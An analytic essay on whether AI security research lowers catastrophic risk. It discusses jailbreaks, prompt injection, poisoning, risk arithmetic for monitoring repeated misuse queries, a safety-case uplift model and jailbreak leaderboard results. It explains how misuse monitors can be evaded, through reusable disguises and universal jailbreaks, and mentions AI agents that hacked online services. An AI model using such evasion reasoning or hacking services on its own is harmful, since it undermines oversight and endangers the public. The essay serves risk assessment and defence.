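# Judging whether AI security research reduces catastrophic risk

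## What would it mean for a security result to reduce catastrophic risk?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. The field grew out of computer security, and its early targets, in the 2000s, were spam filters and computer worm detectors. In the 2010s much of the work moved to image classifiers, and today it centres on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

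Researchers and funders justify much of AI security research by the danger of a catastrophe from advanced AI. That justification is a causal claim. A security result reduces catastrophic risk if it makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. A finding can be correct, original and useful to an online bank without doing either.

### Attacks, detection and robustness

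Security results come in three kinds. An attack shows that a system fails. The BBC article *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the testing company Mindgard got two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot to explain how to make biological weapons. Detection work separates bad inputs, bad users or tampered models from harmless ones. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes how the developer Anthropic found five instances of scientists using its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Robustness work makes failures rarer, for instance by training an image classifier to still recognize a cat after someone has altered the pixels.

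To interpret such a result, a reader needs its threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The attacker's knowledge of the system matters a great deal. Vassilev and colleagues separate white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Black-box attacks are more practical, but researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a system fares against the worst adversary it could meet.

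A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an application gives the model alongside the application's own instructions. That text may be the user's own message (direct injection) or a web page, file or email that the model reads on the user's behalf (indirect injection). In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that the weakness is architectural, because instructions and data sit together in one stretch of text and nothing enforces a boundary between them.

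Papers differ on how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* distinguishes them by aim, defining a jailbreak as an attack that gets past safety guardrails and an injection as one that hijacks the system's task. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the attack literature, distinguishes them by channel and uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive from outside sources. Under that definition, jailbreaking appears in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192.

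Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker controls part of the data the model learns from. Attackers can use it to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. Attackers can also poison the documents that a finished model consults. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, cites an experiment in which adding five malicious texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of documents gave an attack success rate of about 90%, meaning that about 90% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal.

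All these terms depend on the difference between average-case and worst-case behaviour. Average-case behaviour is what a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case behaviour is what it does on the most damaging input an attacker could find. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures something close to each. It tests a model on a hazardous request as written and again after an adversarial rewrite, then compares the answers. A model can do well on the plain request and badly on the rewritten one. Even the second measurement may overstate how well the model resists attack, because someone may find a more effective rewrite than any in the test.

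### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Much of the recorded harm from attacks on AI systems and from criminal use of them is everyday harm, such as fraud, stolen data and offensive output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but say that systematic data on its extent remain limited. *From Models to Services* cites a study of 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets, which ran either on jailbroken commercial models or on models with no safety training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists flaws that exposed private data to injected instructions, including one in the AI assistant of Slack, a workplace chat program. These harms are reason enough to fund security work. But the firms that lose money to them have their own reasons to pay for defences, and courts,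 insurers and police can deal with harm that the defences don't prevent.

A catastrophe differs from other harms in its scale and in whether anyone recovers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "tail risk" for a risk with low probability and large consequences, and "existential risk" for one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The standard example of an AI-assisted catastrophe is a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

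That example is misuse, which is harm caused by people who use an AI system for destructive ends. Loss of control is harm caused by an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and cannot easily stop it from pursuing. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a kind of malfunction, and in their full-blown scenario the system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Vallance makes a similar distinction on a smaller scale between the Moonshot jailbreaks and incidents in which agents (AI systems that act autonomously through software tools) from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic hacked online services. A safeguard that stops hostile users does not obviously help when an agent causes harm without a hostile user directing it.

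The same attack can have very different consequences in different systems. A jailbreak makes a chatbot without tools produce forbidden text, but it can make an agent with access to files, email and a command line take forbidden actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as the most important distinction among prompt-based attacks.

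### The risk equation and nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from the analysis of industrial hazards to show where a piece of safety research might do some good:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Hazard is the severity and prevalence of a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A driver can reduce the risk of injury by slowing down (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, a hazard of 0.8, an exposure of 0.5 and a vulnerability of 0.5 multiply to give a risk of 0.2, and halving the vulnerability reduces it to 0.1. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the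 factors interact, so such numbers shouldn't be treated as measurements.

In their scheme, robustness research lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research, which includes detecting malicious use and hidden behaviour in models, lowers exposure. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, lowers the hazard the systems themselves pose.

An attack result does not by itself change any factor in the product. It shows how large the vulnerability is, and the risk stays the same until somebody uses that information. A developer may repair the flaw, which reduces vulnerability, or hold back the release, which reduces exposure. Repairs can also reduce the hazard, since Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that removing vulnerabilities makes attacks more expensive and so deters some attackers. But a criminal may use the result before the developer does. Detection also depends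 on what people do next, though to a lesser degree, because an alarm lowers exposure only if someone responds to it.

The factors are multiplied separately for each hazard, and total risk is the sum of those products, each weighted by the hazard's probability. A filter that halves a chatbot's vulnerability to scammers halves the scam term but doesn't change the pandemic term. The factors also affect one another. A developer who trusts a new defence may release a model sooner or more widely, which raises exposure even as vulnerability falls. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed this worry about a false sense of security in 2022. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort that could create one, though they thought the field should watch for the problem later.

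Another version of the equation divides by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This is little help to a reviewer comparing risks, since one infinite risk can't be ranked above another, but it does show why prevention matters so much more when there is no second chance.

For measuring prevention, Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines of reliability". A safeguard that works with probability $p$ has $k$ nines, where

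$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. The scale makes weak safeguards easy to spot. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports tests by the networking company Cisco in which attacks on major chatbots succeeded up to 88% of the time. In the worst case, then, the safeguards held in 12% of attempts, which is 0.06 of a nine.

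Each extra nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold. If a civilisation faces the same chance of permanent failure, $1-p$, every year, its expected lifetime is $1/(1-p)$ years. With $k$ nines, that is $10^k$ years, so each added nine makes it ten times longer. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude from a simple model of this sort that more nines remain worth having, without steeply diminishing returns.

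The conclusion applies to the reliability of the whole system, but a security paper normally reports the reliability of one part. If half the danger comes through other models that lack a given filter, even a perfect filter only halves the total risk, which adds about 0.3 nines to the system's reliability. Using a success rate over test prompts as $p$ is also a problem, because that rate is an average, and an attacker who finds one jailbreak that works every time can keep using it.

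### Five questions

A theory of change is the series of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a good outcome. For a security result, those steps run from a published finding to a lower chance of catastrophe. Several of them can fail, and whether they all succeed depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is the result true under strong testing?
2. Does it hold for the systems and attackers that matter?
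3. Does the weakness lie on a path to catastrophe?
4. Will anyone act on it?
5. Would the benefit have come anyway, or does the result help attackers more than defenders?

Strong testing comes first because so many published defences have been tested only weakly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that a decade of work brought slow progress even on toy problems, often because evaluations lacked rigour, and that language models have made matters worse. Some cryptographic schemes can be proved secure, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so developers adopt defences because they appear to work. The usual remedy for weak testing is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *From Models to Services* cites simple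 adaptive attacks that succeeded almost every time against many safety-trained models. An attack paper needs a different check, of whether the answers it counted as successes were really harmful.

Even if a result survives all that, it can concern systems or attackers that matter little to catastrophic risk. A white-box attack on a small public model may not work on a commercial model behind a filter. A defence that stops a casual attacker may not slow down a well-funded laboratory, which may not need a chatbot at all.

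People disagree about how strictly to require a link between a security result and catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding that every project show a direct link to some failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and that a strict demand would exclude work that makes safety features cheaper, improves monitoring tools or strengthens an organisation's safety culture. Their point about accidents is fair, but applied without limit it would admit almost any security paper, since almost any can claim to improve safety culture. A reasonable compromise is to accept an indirect link when the researchers explain it in enough detail for someone else to dispute it. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a worksheet, the X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers can explain this link.

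Someone then has to act on the result. In notes on a lecture by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, Luca Vaudano records Carlini's test for whether security work matters, which is whether it leads people who do not care about security to change what they do. Carlini judged his own field harshly by that test, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been identical if adversarial machine learning, including its thousands of papers on adversarial images, had never existed. Moonshot responded to Mindgard with an internal review, which is a start but does not by itself fix the problem.

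The last question is about the work's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company's own testers would have found the same flaw a month later, the outside researcher's contribution was to find it a month sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the related point that one more researcher adds little to a crowded problem. The effect can also be negative, because many findings are dual use, meaning they can help attackers as well as defenders.

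An old result and a recent one show how much true findings can differ in their bearing on catastrophic risk. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by the student research group labsix, shows a photograph of a tabby cat, altered so slightly that a person still sees a cat, that a Google image classifier labelled as guacamole. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives the classifier's confidence as 88% for "tabby cat" before the change and 99% for "guacamole" after it. Anyone with the classifier can check the result, so it does very well on truth. It does worse on realistic conditions, because rotating the altered picture a little brought back the right label, though the group went on to 3D-print a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle from every angle. As for a path to catastrophe, Carlini says "No one is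 going to turn cats into guacamole," but he values the result because it points to a fundamental weakness in machine learning models generally. That is an indirect path of the kind Hendrycks and Mazeika want reviewers to allow.

A jailbroken model that gives advice on biological weapons is more clearly relevant to catastrophic risk. The public uses these systems, and the route from the answer to mass death is short enough to describe in a sentence. But it is harder to establish that the attack succeeded than it was for the cat. An attack success rate counts answers, and checking whether the advice in them would work takes an expert and perhaps a laboratory. A further comparison is needed to find out whether the advice gives a would-be attacker anything beyond what a search engine and a library already offer.

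## Does making models harder to misuse lower the chance of a catastrophe?

Jailbreaks get chatbots to give help they should refuse. The usual argument for research on stopping them is that a capable enough chatbot could help someone kill a great many people, so a model that resists jailbreaks makes a catastrophe less likely. The AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara made this argument at length in December 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that developers could keep the risk low even if people could still jailbreak their models. The two disagreed mainly about how good a developer's monitoring has to be, which depends on how many times an attacker must ask for help.

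### O'Gara's case and Greenblatt's reply

O'Gara thought biological terrorism was the most convincing example. He accepted that the models of 2023 might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress that he expected this to change within two or three years. The refusals meant to protect the public were also easy to get around, and undergraduates at MIT had done so in a class exercise.

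O'Gara also cited two experiments from 2023. In one, by Zou and colleagues, automatically generated prompts produced harmful behaviour in 46.9% of attempts on GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. In the other, by Shah and colleagues, prompts telling Claude 2 to adopt a persona worked 61.0% of the time. Attackers can choose their method, so the higher figure better indicates how safe Claude 2 was. O'Gara expected no quick fix, since a decade of work on similar attacks had not produced one. He wanted more people and money devoted to the problem, but suggested that it make up at most 5 or 10% of the research that safety-minded people produce.

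His argument required closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers, to be more dangerous than open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It also required that people who want to do harm be able to get access to closed models.

Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this but thought O'Gara underrated the alternatives to a robust model. He imagined a small team that wants to build a biological weapon but has no top experts and keeps getting stuck, perhaps as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. To make progress, the team would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which he took to mean at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. Each query would give the model's developer another chance to notice the team.

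Under Greenblatt's plan, the developer removes virology and synthetic biology from the main model's training data, so that the model knows little about either. Users who need biology get a separate model after the developer checks their identity. Automated monitors score every query to that model, people read the most suspicious fraction (between 0.01% and 1%), and the developer bans offenders and reports them to the police. Users don't find out that a monitor has flagged them until they are banned, so they can't practise evading the monitors. As a test of the plan, Greenblatt proposed that a team of biologists and language model experts should be unable to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without a very high chance of being caught.

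O'Gara answered by estimating the cost of having people review queries. If a ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 and sends 300 queries a month, reviewing each query for 15 seconds would take an hour and a quarter. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour. He also estimated the cost for Google, which handles about 3 trillion searches a year. Reviewing them all at one cent each would cost $30 billion, about two-thirds of the profit he attributed to Google's search business. A cautious company might pay that much, but he doubted that most would. Automated monitors could cut the cost by 99% if they reliably cleared 99% of queries as safe, but he thought that would probably require more robust monitors than anyone had.

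Greenblatt thought this standard for monitors was far too high. If an attacker has to send a hundred bad queries, a monitor doesn't have to catch all of them, or even most.

### The arithmetic of repeated queries

Suppose the developer can afford to have people read one query in a thousand, and sets the monitors to flag that many. At O'Gara's price of one cent each, that brings the $30 billion down to $30 million. Suppose also that at this setting the monitors catch a skilled attacker's query only 5% of the time. If an attack needs $n$ queries and the monitors catch each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

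$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

For $q = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, this probability is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, so monitors that miss 95% of attack queries would still stop nearly every attacker who sends 100 of them.

The result depends heavily on $n$, and on how many people try. The table below uses the same 5% monitors throughout.

| Queries the attack needs | Chance of catching one attacker | Expected number who finish, out of 200 | Chance that at least one of the 200 finishes |
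|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 120 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 15 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 70% |

An evaluation of these monitors would measure an attack success rate of 95% per query in all three rows. At that rate, a single attacker who needs 100 queries has a 0.6% chance of finishing, but with 200 attackers who need 10 queries each, more than a hundred would succeed.

Greenblatt raised the problem of 200 attackers himself. He proposed that if more than three police investigations were open at once, the developer would either close the biology service or pay for enough human review to make failure five times less likely. In the bottom row of the table, a fivefold cut would bring the 70% down to 21%. To achieve that, the monitors would only need to go from catching 5% of attack queries to catching about 6.5%. This supports Greenblatt's view that modest monitors can be enough,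 but also O'Gara's view that better ones are worth paying for.

The formula assumes that the monitors are just as likely to catch a query after missing earlier ones. This is unlikely to hold for an attacker who has found a good disguise. Suppose 100 of 200 attackers have a disguise that always works, and the monitors catch the other 100 attackers 10% of the time per query. The average is still 5%. Over 100 queries, the developer will catch almost everyone in the second group and nobody in the first, so about 100 attackers finish instead of the one or two the formula gives. In the extreme case, where the monitors catch either all of an attacker's queries or none, the chance of catching an attacker stays at 5% however many queries the attack needs.

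Greenblatt's rule against letting users practise and his use of several different kinds of monitors are both meant to prevent this. Neither helps much if one person finds a reliable disguise and shares it. O'Gara thought the models of 2023 could probably meet the 5% requirement, but worried that new attacks, especially ones hidden in images, might get past monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt replied that some of the monitors could ignore the images and read only what the model wrote. O'Gara also pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested any of this.

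The number of queries is also a guess. Greenblatt acknowledged that a few really good answers, somewhere between 1 and 30, could make the difference. He thought this unlikely but called it a possible crux. The 5% monitors catch 78.5% of attackers who make 30 queries, but only 5% of those who make one.

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model adds to the harm from cybercrime mostly by making their labour cheaper, and the damage grows with the number of queries. Greenblatt guessed that a developer who wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might only need to keep the number of criminal queries to 100,000 or fewer, which works out at $1,000 of damage per query. Monitors for cybercrime can therefore miss far more queries than monitors for biology, where a few hundred may be too many. He also expected society to notice large-scale hacking and restrict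 access to the models long before the damage became catastrophic.

For these reasons, he doubted that misuse of closed models was the best thing for most altruistic researchers to work on. He was not convinced that AI help made an attack that kills more than 100 million people much more likely, given the laboratory work it would require, but he noted that people who know more about the subject are worried.

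### From evasion time to expected deaths

Counting the queries a jailbreak takes doesn't show how long an attacker will keep trying. Someone who needs a week to find one may give up, or may regard a week as a small part of a year's project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a model that accounts for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The example in the paper is for an imaginary developer whose AI system could, without safeguards, help novices do large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

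The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing the harm. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). This gives an evasion-cost curve for each team member, which shows how many requests that person got fulfilled after a given number of hours.

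Bans are hard to test this way because a tester who loses their account stops testing. Clymer and colleagues would therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add time to their scores. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines all the curves and extends them beyond the hours the testers spent. For the result to be conservative, the testers have to be better at this than novices. They also need to be paid well for success and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder may want the release to go ahead.

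The second half of the method turns time into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, $a$, the expected damage from a successful one, $D$, and the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, $f_T(t)$. They also estimate $p(t)$, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time $t$. This last estimate depends on what help is available, so there are three versions of it: with no AI assistant (none), with an assistant that has no safeguards (pre), and with a safeguarded assistant (post). Uplift is the extra risk of harm that exists because the model is available:

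$$U = R(\text{post}) - R(\text{none})$$

and in each situation the risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

with the matching version of $p$. The paper has a slip here. Its equation for $R(\text{none})$ contains the probability for the assistant without safeguards, where the definitions call for the probability with no assistant at all.

The evasion-cost curve enters through the last equation:

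$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who makes $Q$ requests a week needs $r/Q$ weeks to make $r$ requests of an assistant without safeguards. Safeguards add $E(r)$ weeks, so the attacker needs $r/Q + E(r)$ weeks to reach the same chance of success. On a graph of the chance of success against time, this shifts the whole curve to the right, and some attackers give up before they reach the part where it rises.

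This example uses invented figures to show how the parts combine. Suppose there are two attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people. Half the attackers give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Each week of useful work with the safeguarded assistant requires another week of getting around the safeguards, so attackers make 5 weeks of progress in 10 weeks and 15 weeks of progress in 30. The third row of the table therefore gives the chances of success that an attacker facing no safeguards would have after 5 and 15 weeks.

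| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 1% | 100 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1,200 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 4% | 450 |

The top row comes from $2 \times 10{,}000 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.01) = 100$, and the others work the same way. The uplift is $450 - 100 = 350$ expected deaths a year. Without safeguards it would be 1,100, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the danger the assistant adds. The printed version of the equation would give an uplift of $450 - 1{,}200 = -750$, as if releasing the assistant saved 750 lives a year. That version can never give a positive number, because safeguards never make an attacker faster.

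The model also omits the attacker's option to stop using the assistant. Suppose each useful week required five weeks of evasion. Thirty weeks would then produce five weeks of progress and a 0.5% chance of success, less than the 1% chance without any AI. A sensible attacker would drop the assistant, so the uplift would be zero, but the equations again give a negative number. A developer using them would need to set a floor of zero.

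The model is most useful to a reviewer for the quantity it uses to measure robustness. Suppose a defence raises the time to find a jailbreak from one hour to ten. If one jailbreak is enough for a whole 30-week project, the defence adds only nine hours to the project and barely changes the expected number of deaths, even though it makes attacks ten times harder by one measure.

### Six assumptions and a three-month delay

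Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
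5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would make to an assistant without safeguards, and simply spend more time on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The second and third are doubtful once a good jailbreak becomes public, because it may lead people to try who otherwise would not have, and it helps all of them at once. The fourth leaves out the possibility that a model makes the weapon deadlier as well as quicker to build, which would mean a larger $D$ in the equations.

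A developer also has to know how fast risk can rise after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which novices start their attempts at random times. Partway through, they introduced a universal jailbreak, a simple recipe for rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. The risk then rises and levels off at a higher level. In their example, it takes three months to cross the danger threshold, because attempts are slow and people already making one need time to benefit from the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix such problems within one month, well before the risk would cross the threshold.

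The three months come from the example settings, not from a measurement. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm within days. The simulation also rests on three assumptions. The first is that a model whose safeguards have failed is as useful as one that never had any, which *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports. The second is that an attacker's progress depends only on how far along they already are and which assistant they have. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which is the same weak point as before.

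How likely a real developer is to react within a month depends partly on whether it hears about the jailbreak, and the safety case relies on a bounty for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and that developers generally dispute how serious a report is and set their own timetable for acting on it. The last resort in the safety case, restricting access to the model, is at least feasible. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had Anthropic restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over their hacking abilities, and had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

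Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. Cautious estimates would help, but too many would burden companies with false alarms. They also acknowledge that the method works badly for harms that need only a few requests, or that an attacker can reach by many routes, since no set of test requests will cover them all. The safety case rests on expert judgement alone at several important steps, such as whether the test requests are representative and whether the assumptions are conservative. They argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right for comparing two safeguards, where many of the errors cancel out, but less convincing for claiming that the risk is below a particular number.

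### How deployed safeguards have held up

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues described existing models as highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, citing tests by the US and British governments' AI institutes. By then, developers were adding protection for their most capable models. Anthropic had just activated a stricter set of safeguards. A team there led by Mrinank Sharma had also put classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, through thousands of hours of red teaming.

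By mid-2026 the leading developers differed widely in how well their models resisted misuse. In July, the testing organisation FAR.AI compared four of these models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by experts, using requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area, a looser definition than the one in the safety case.

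| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

At $58, the evasion cost in the uplift model is close to zero. The two zeros are harder to interpret. If the 1,000 combinations are a fair sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them still allows, at 95% confidence, for up to about 0.3% of all variants to work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which are among the most powerful. Zhu and colleagues ran one such attack against deployed safeguards for their study, and got other substantive jailbreaks through their work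 with the British and American government testers. The zeros are therefore good evidence of protection against a novice with a list of known tricks, but weaker evidence of protection against a skilled team.

The totals in the table also combine areas that matter very differently for catastrophe. Ten of the expert combinations were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none were for Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. Someone worried mainly about pandemics would therefore be less concerned about Grok 4.5 than someone looking only at its 385 universal jailbreaks.

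Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, gives more recent figures for the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%. These are far below the 88% that Cisco reported for its most successful attacks on major chatbots, but the gap does not measure progress, because different testers use different attacks and define success differently.

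Even at rates this low, an attacker who keeps trying may get through. At 2.9% per attempt, 24 independent attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. If each attempt also carries a 5% chance that the developer permanently bans the attacker before the answer arrives, the chance of ever getting through is about 36%, and the chance of getting through ten separate times is roughly 1 in 30,000. This is Greenblatt's argument again, and it has the same weakness. If the first success is a universal jailbreak, the other nine take almost no extra effort. A per-attempt rate is therefore hard to translate into risk without knowing how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back and whether a successful one can be reused.

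Average success rates also hide differences in skill. In one set of Gray Swan's public red-teaming results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. The typical participant may be a fair stand-in for a novice, but the attacker to worry about is closer in skill to the best participants or has read what they posted.

Developers' own figures need even more care. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. A refusal rate measures resistance to attackers only if the people who wrote the requests were trying hard to avoid a refusal.

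Successful jailbreaks also vary in how serious they are. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after the restrictions, it published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 and isn't assessed further. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every security scanner detects it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum,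 an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

The Log4Shell example is another case of subtracting $R(\text{none})$, and O'Gara's condition that closed models must be more dangerous than open ones applies here too. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards on a developer's servers don't affect a model that an attacker has downloaded. If biology follows the same pattern, perfect safeguards on today's best closed model would only delay attackers' access to its abilities by around half a year. That delay could still be very valuable if other defences, such as vaccines or screening of DNA orders, improve in the meantime.

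Attackers can also switch to another company's model, as Timm and colleagues warn terrorists could do if one model refuses to help. If Gemini or Grok can do what the attacker needs, making Claude harder to jailbreak adds almost no protection. The same amount of work on the least protected of the capable models would achieve much more. That work may be fairly easy, because Timm and colleagues say that the defences the less protected models lack are publicly described and already in use at other companies. The developers of those models need to adopt known methods, and a new paper on robustness may not lead them to do so.

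Safeguards also hinder some defensive work. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests to be surer of stopping harmful ones, and it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the blocked requests come from people looking for flaws in their own software to fix. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so a filter that is too broad leaves open some flaws that defenders would have fixed.

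### Have jailbreaks led to serious harm?

People have used AI models in serious crimes. Timm and colleagues cite cases of individuals using them to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups using them in combat and daily operations, and states using them in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks.

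It is harder to say how much jailbreaks contributed. Someone planning a crime can get help by asking questions that look innocent, or by using a model that has no safeguards. To blame a jailbreak, an investigator would have to show that the model would otherwise have refused, that its answer made a difference to the attack, and that the attacker couldn't easily have found the same help elsewhere. Knowing that an attacker used a chatbot doesn't establish any of this. The cases do show that people with violent aims turn to these systems for help. O'Gara made an argument that relies on this premise before there was much evidence for it.

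Cases of AI misuse involving a shooting or a bombing are weaker evidence about catastrophe, since causing a pandemic is a different kind of project. The lack of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 1% a year, three years without one would be 97% likely, and even at 10% a year they would be 73% likely.

Better evidence has to come from the steps in between. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a study that first searched for jailbreaks and then tested the results in a laboratory, which addresses the doubt about whether harmful-looking answers would work in practice. Developers' records of the people they have banned or reported are another source of evidence. Greenblatt expected that any serious attempts at misuse would show how well the safeguards had worked. The five instances of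 worrying biological research that Anthropic identified are a small start, though they include only the people it noticed.

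## Do attacks by people tell us anything about AI that misbehaves by itself?

A jailbroken chatbot that helps a terrorist is doing what a person asked, whereas in a loss of control nobody asks for the harm. Many researchers who study attacks say their work is relevant to loss of control too. In both cases a model departs from what its developer intended, so a weakness that lets a person break a model might also let the model go wrong by itself. Whether this inference holds depends on which system the attack broke and what it took to break it.

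### When one model judges another

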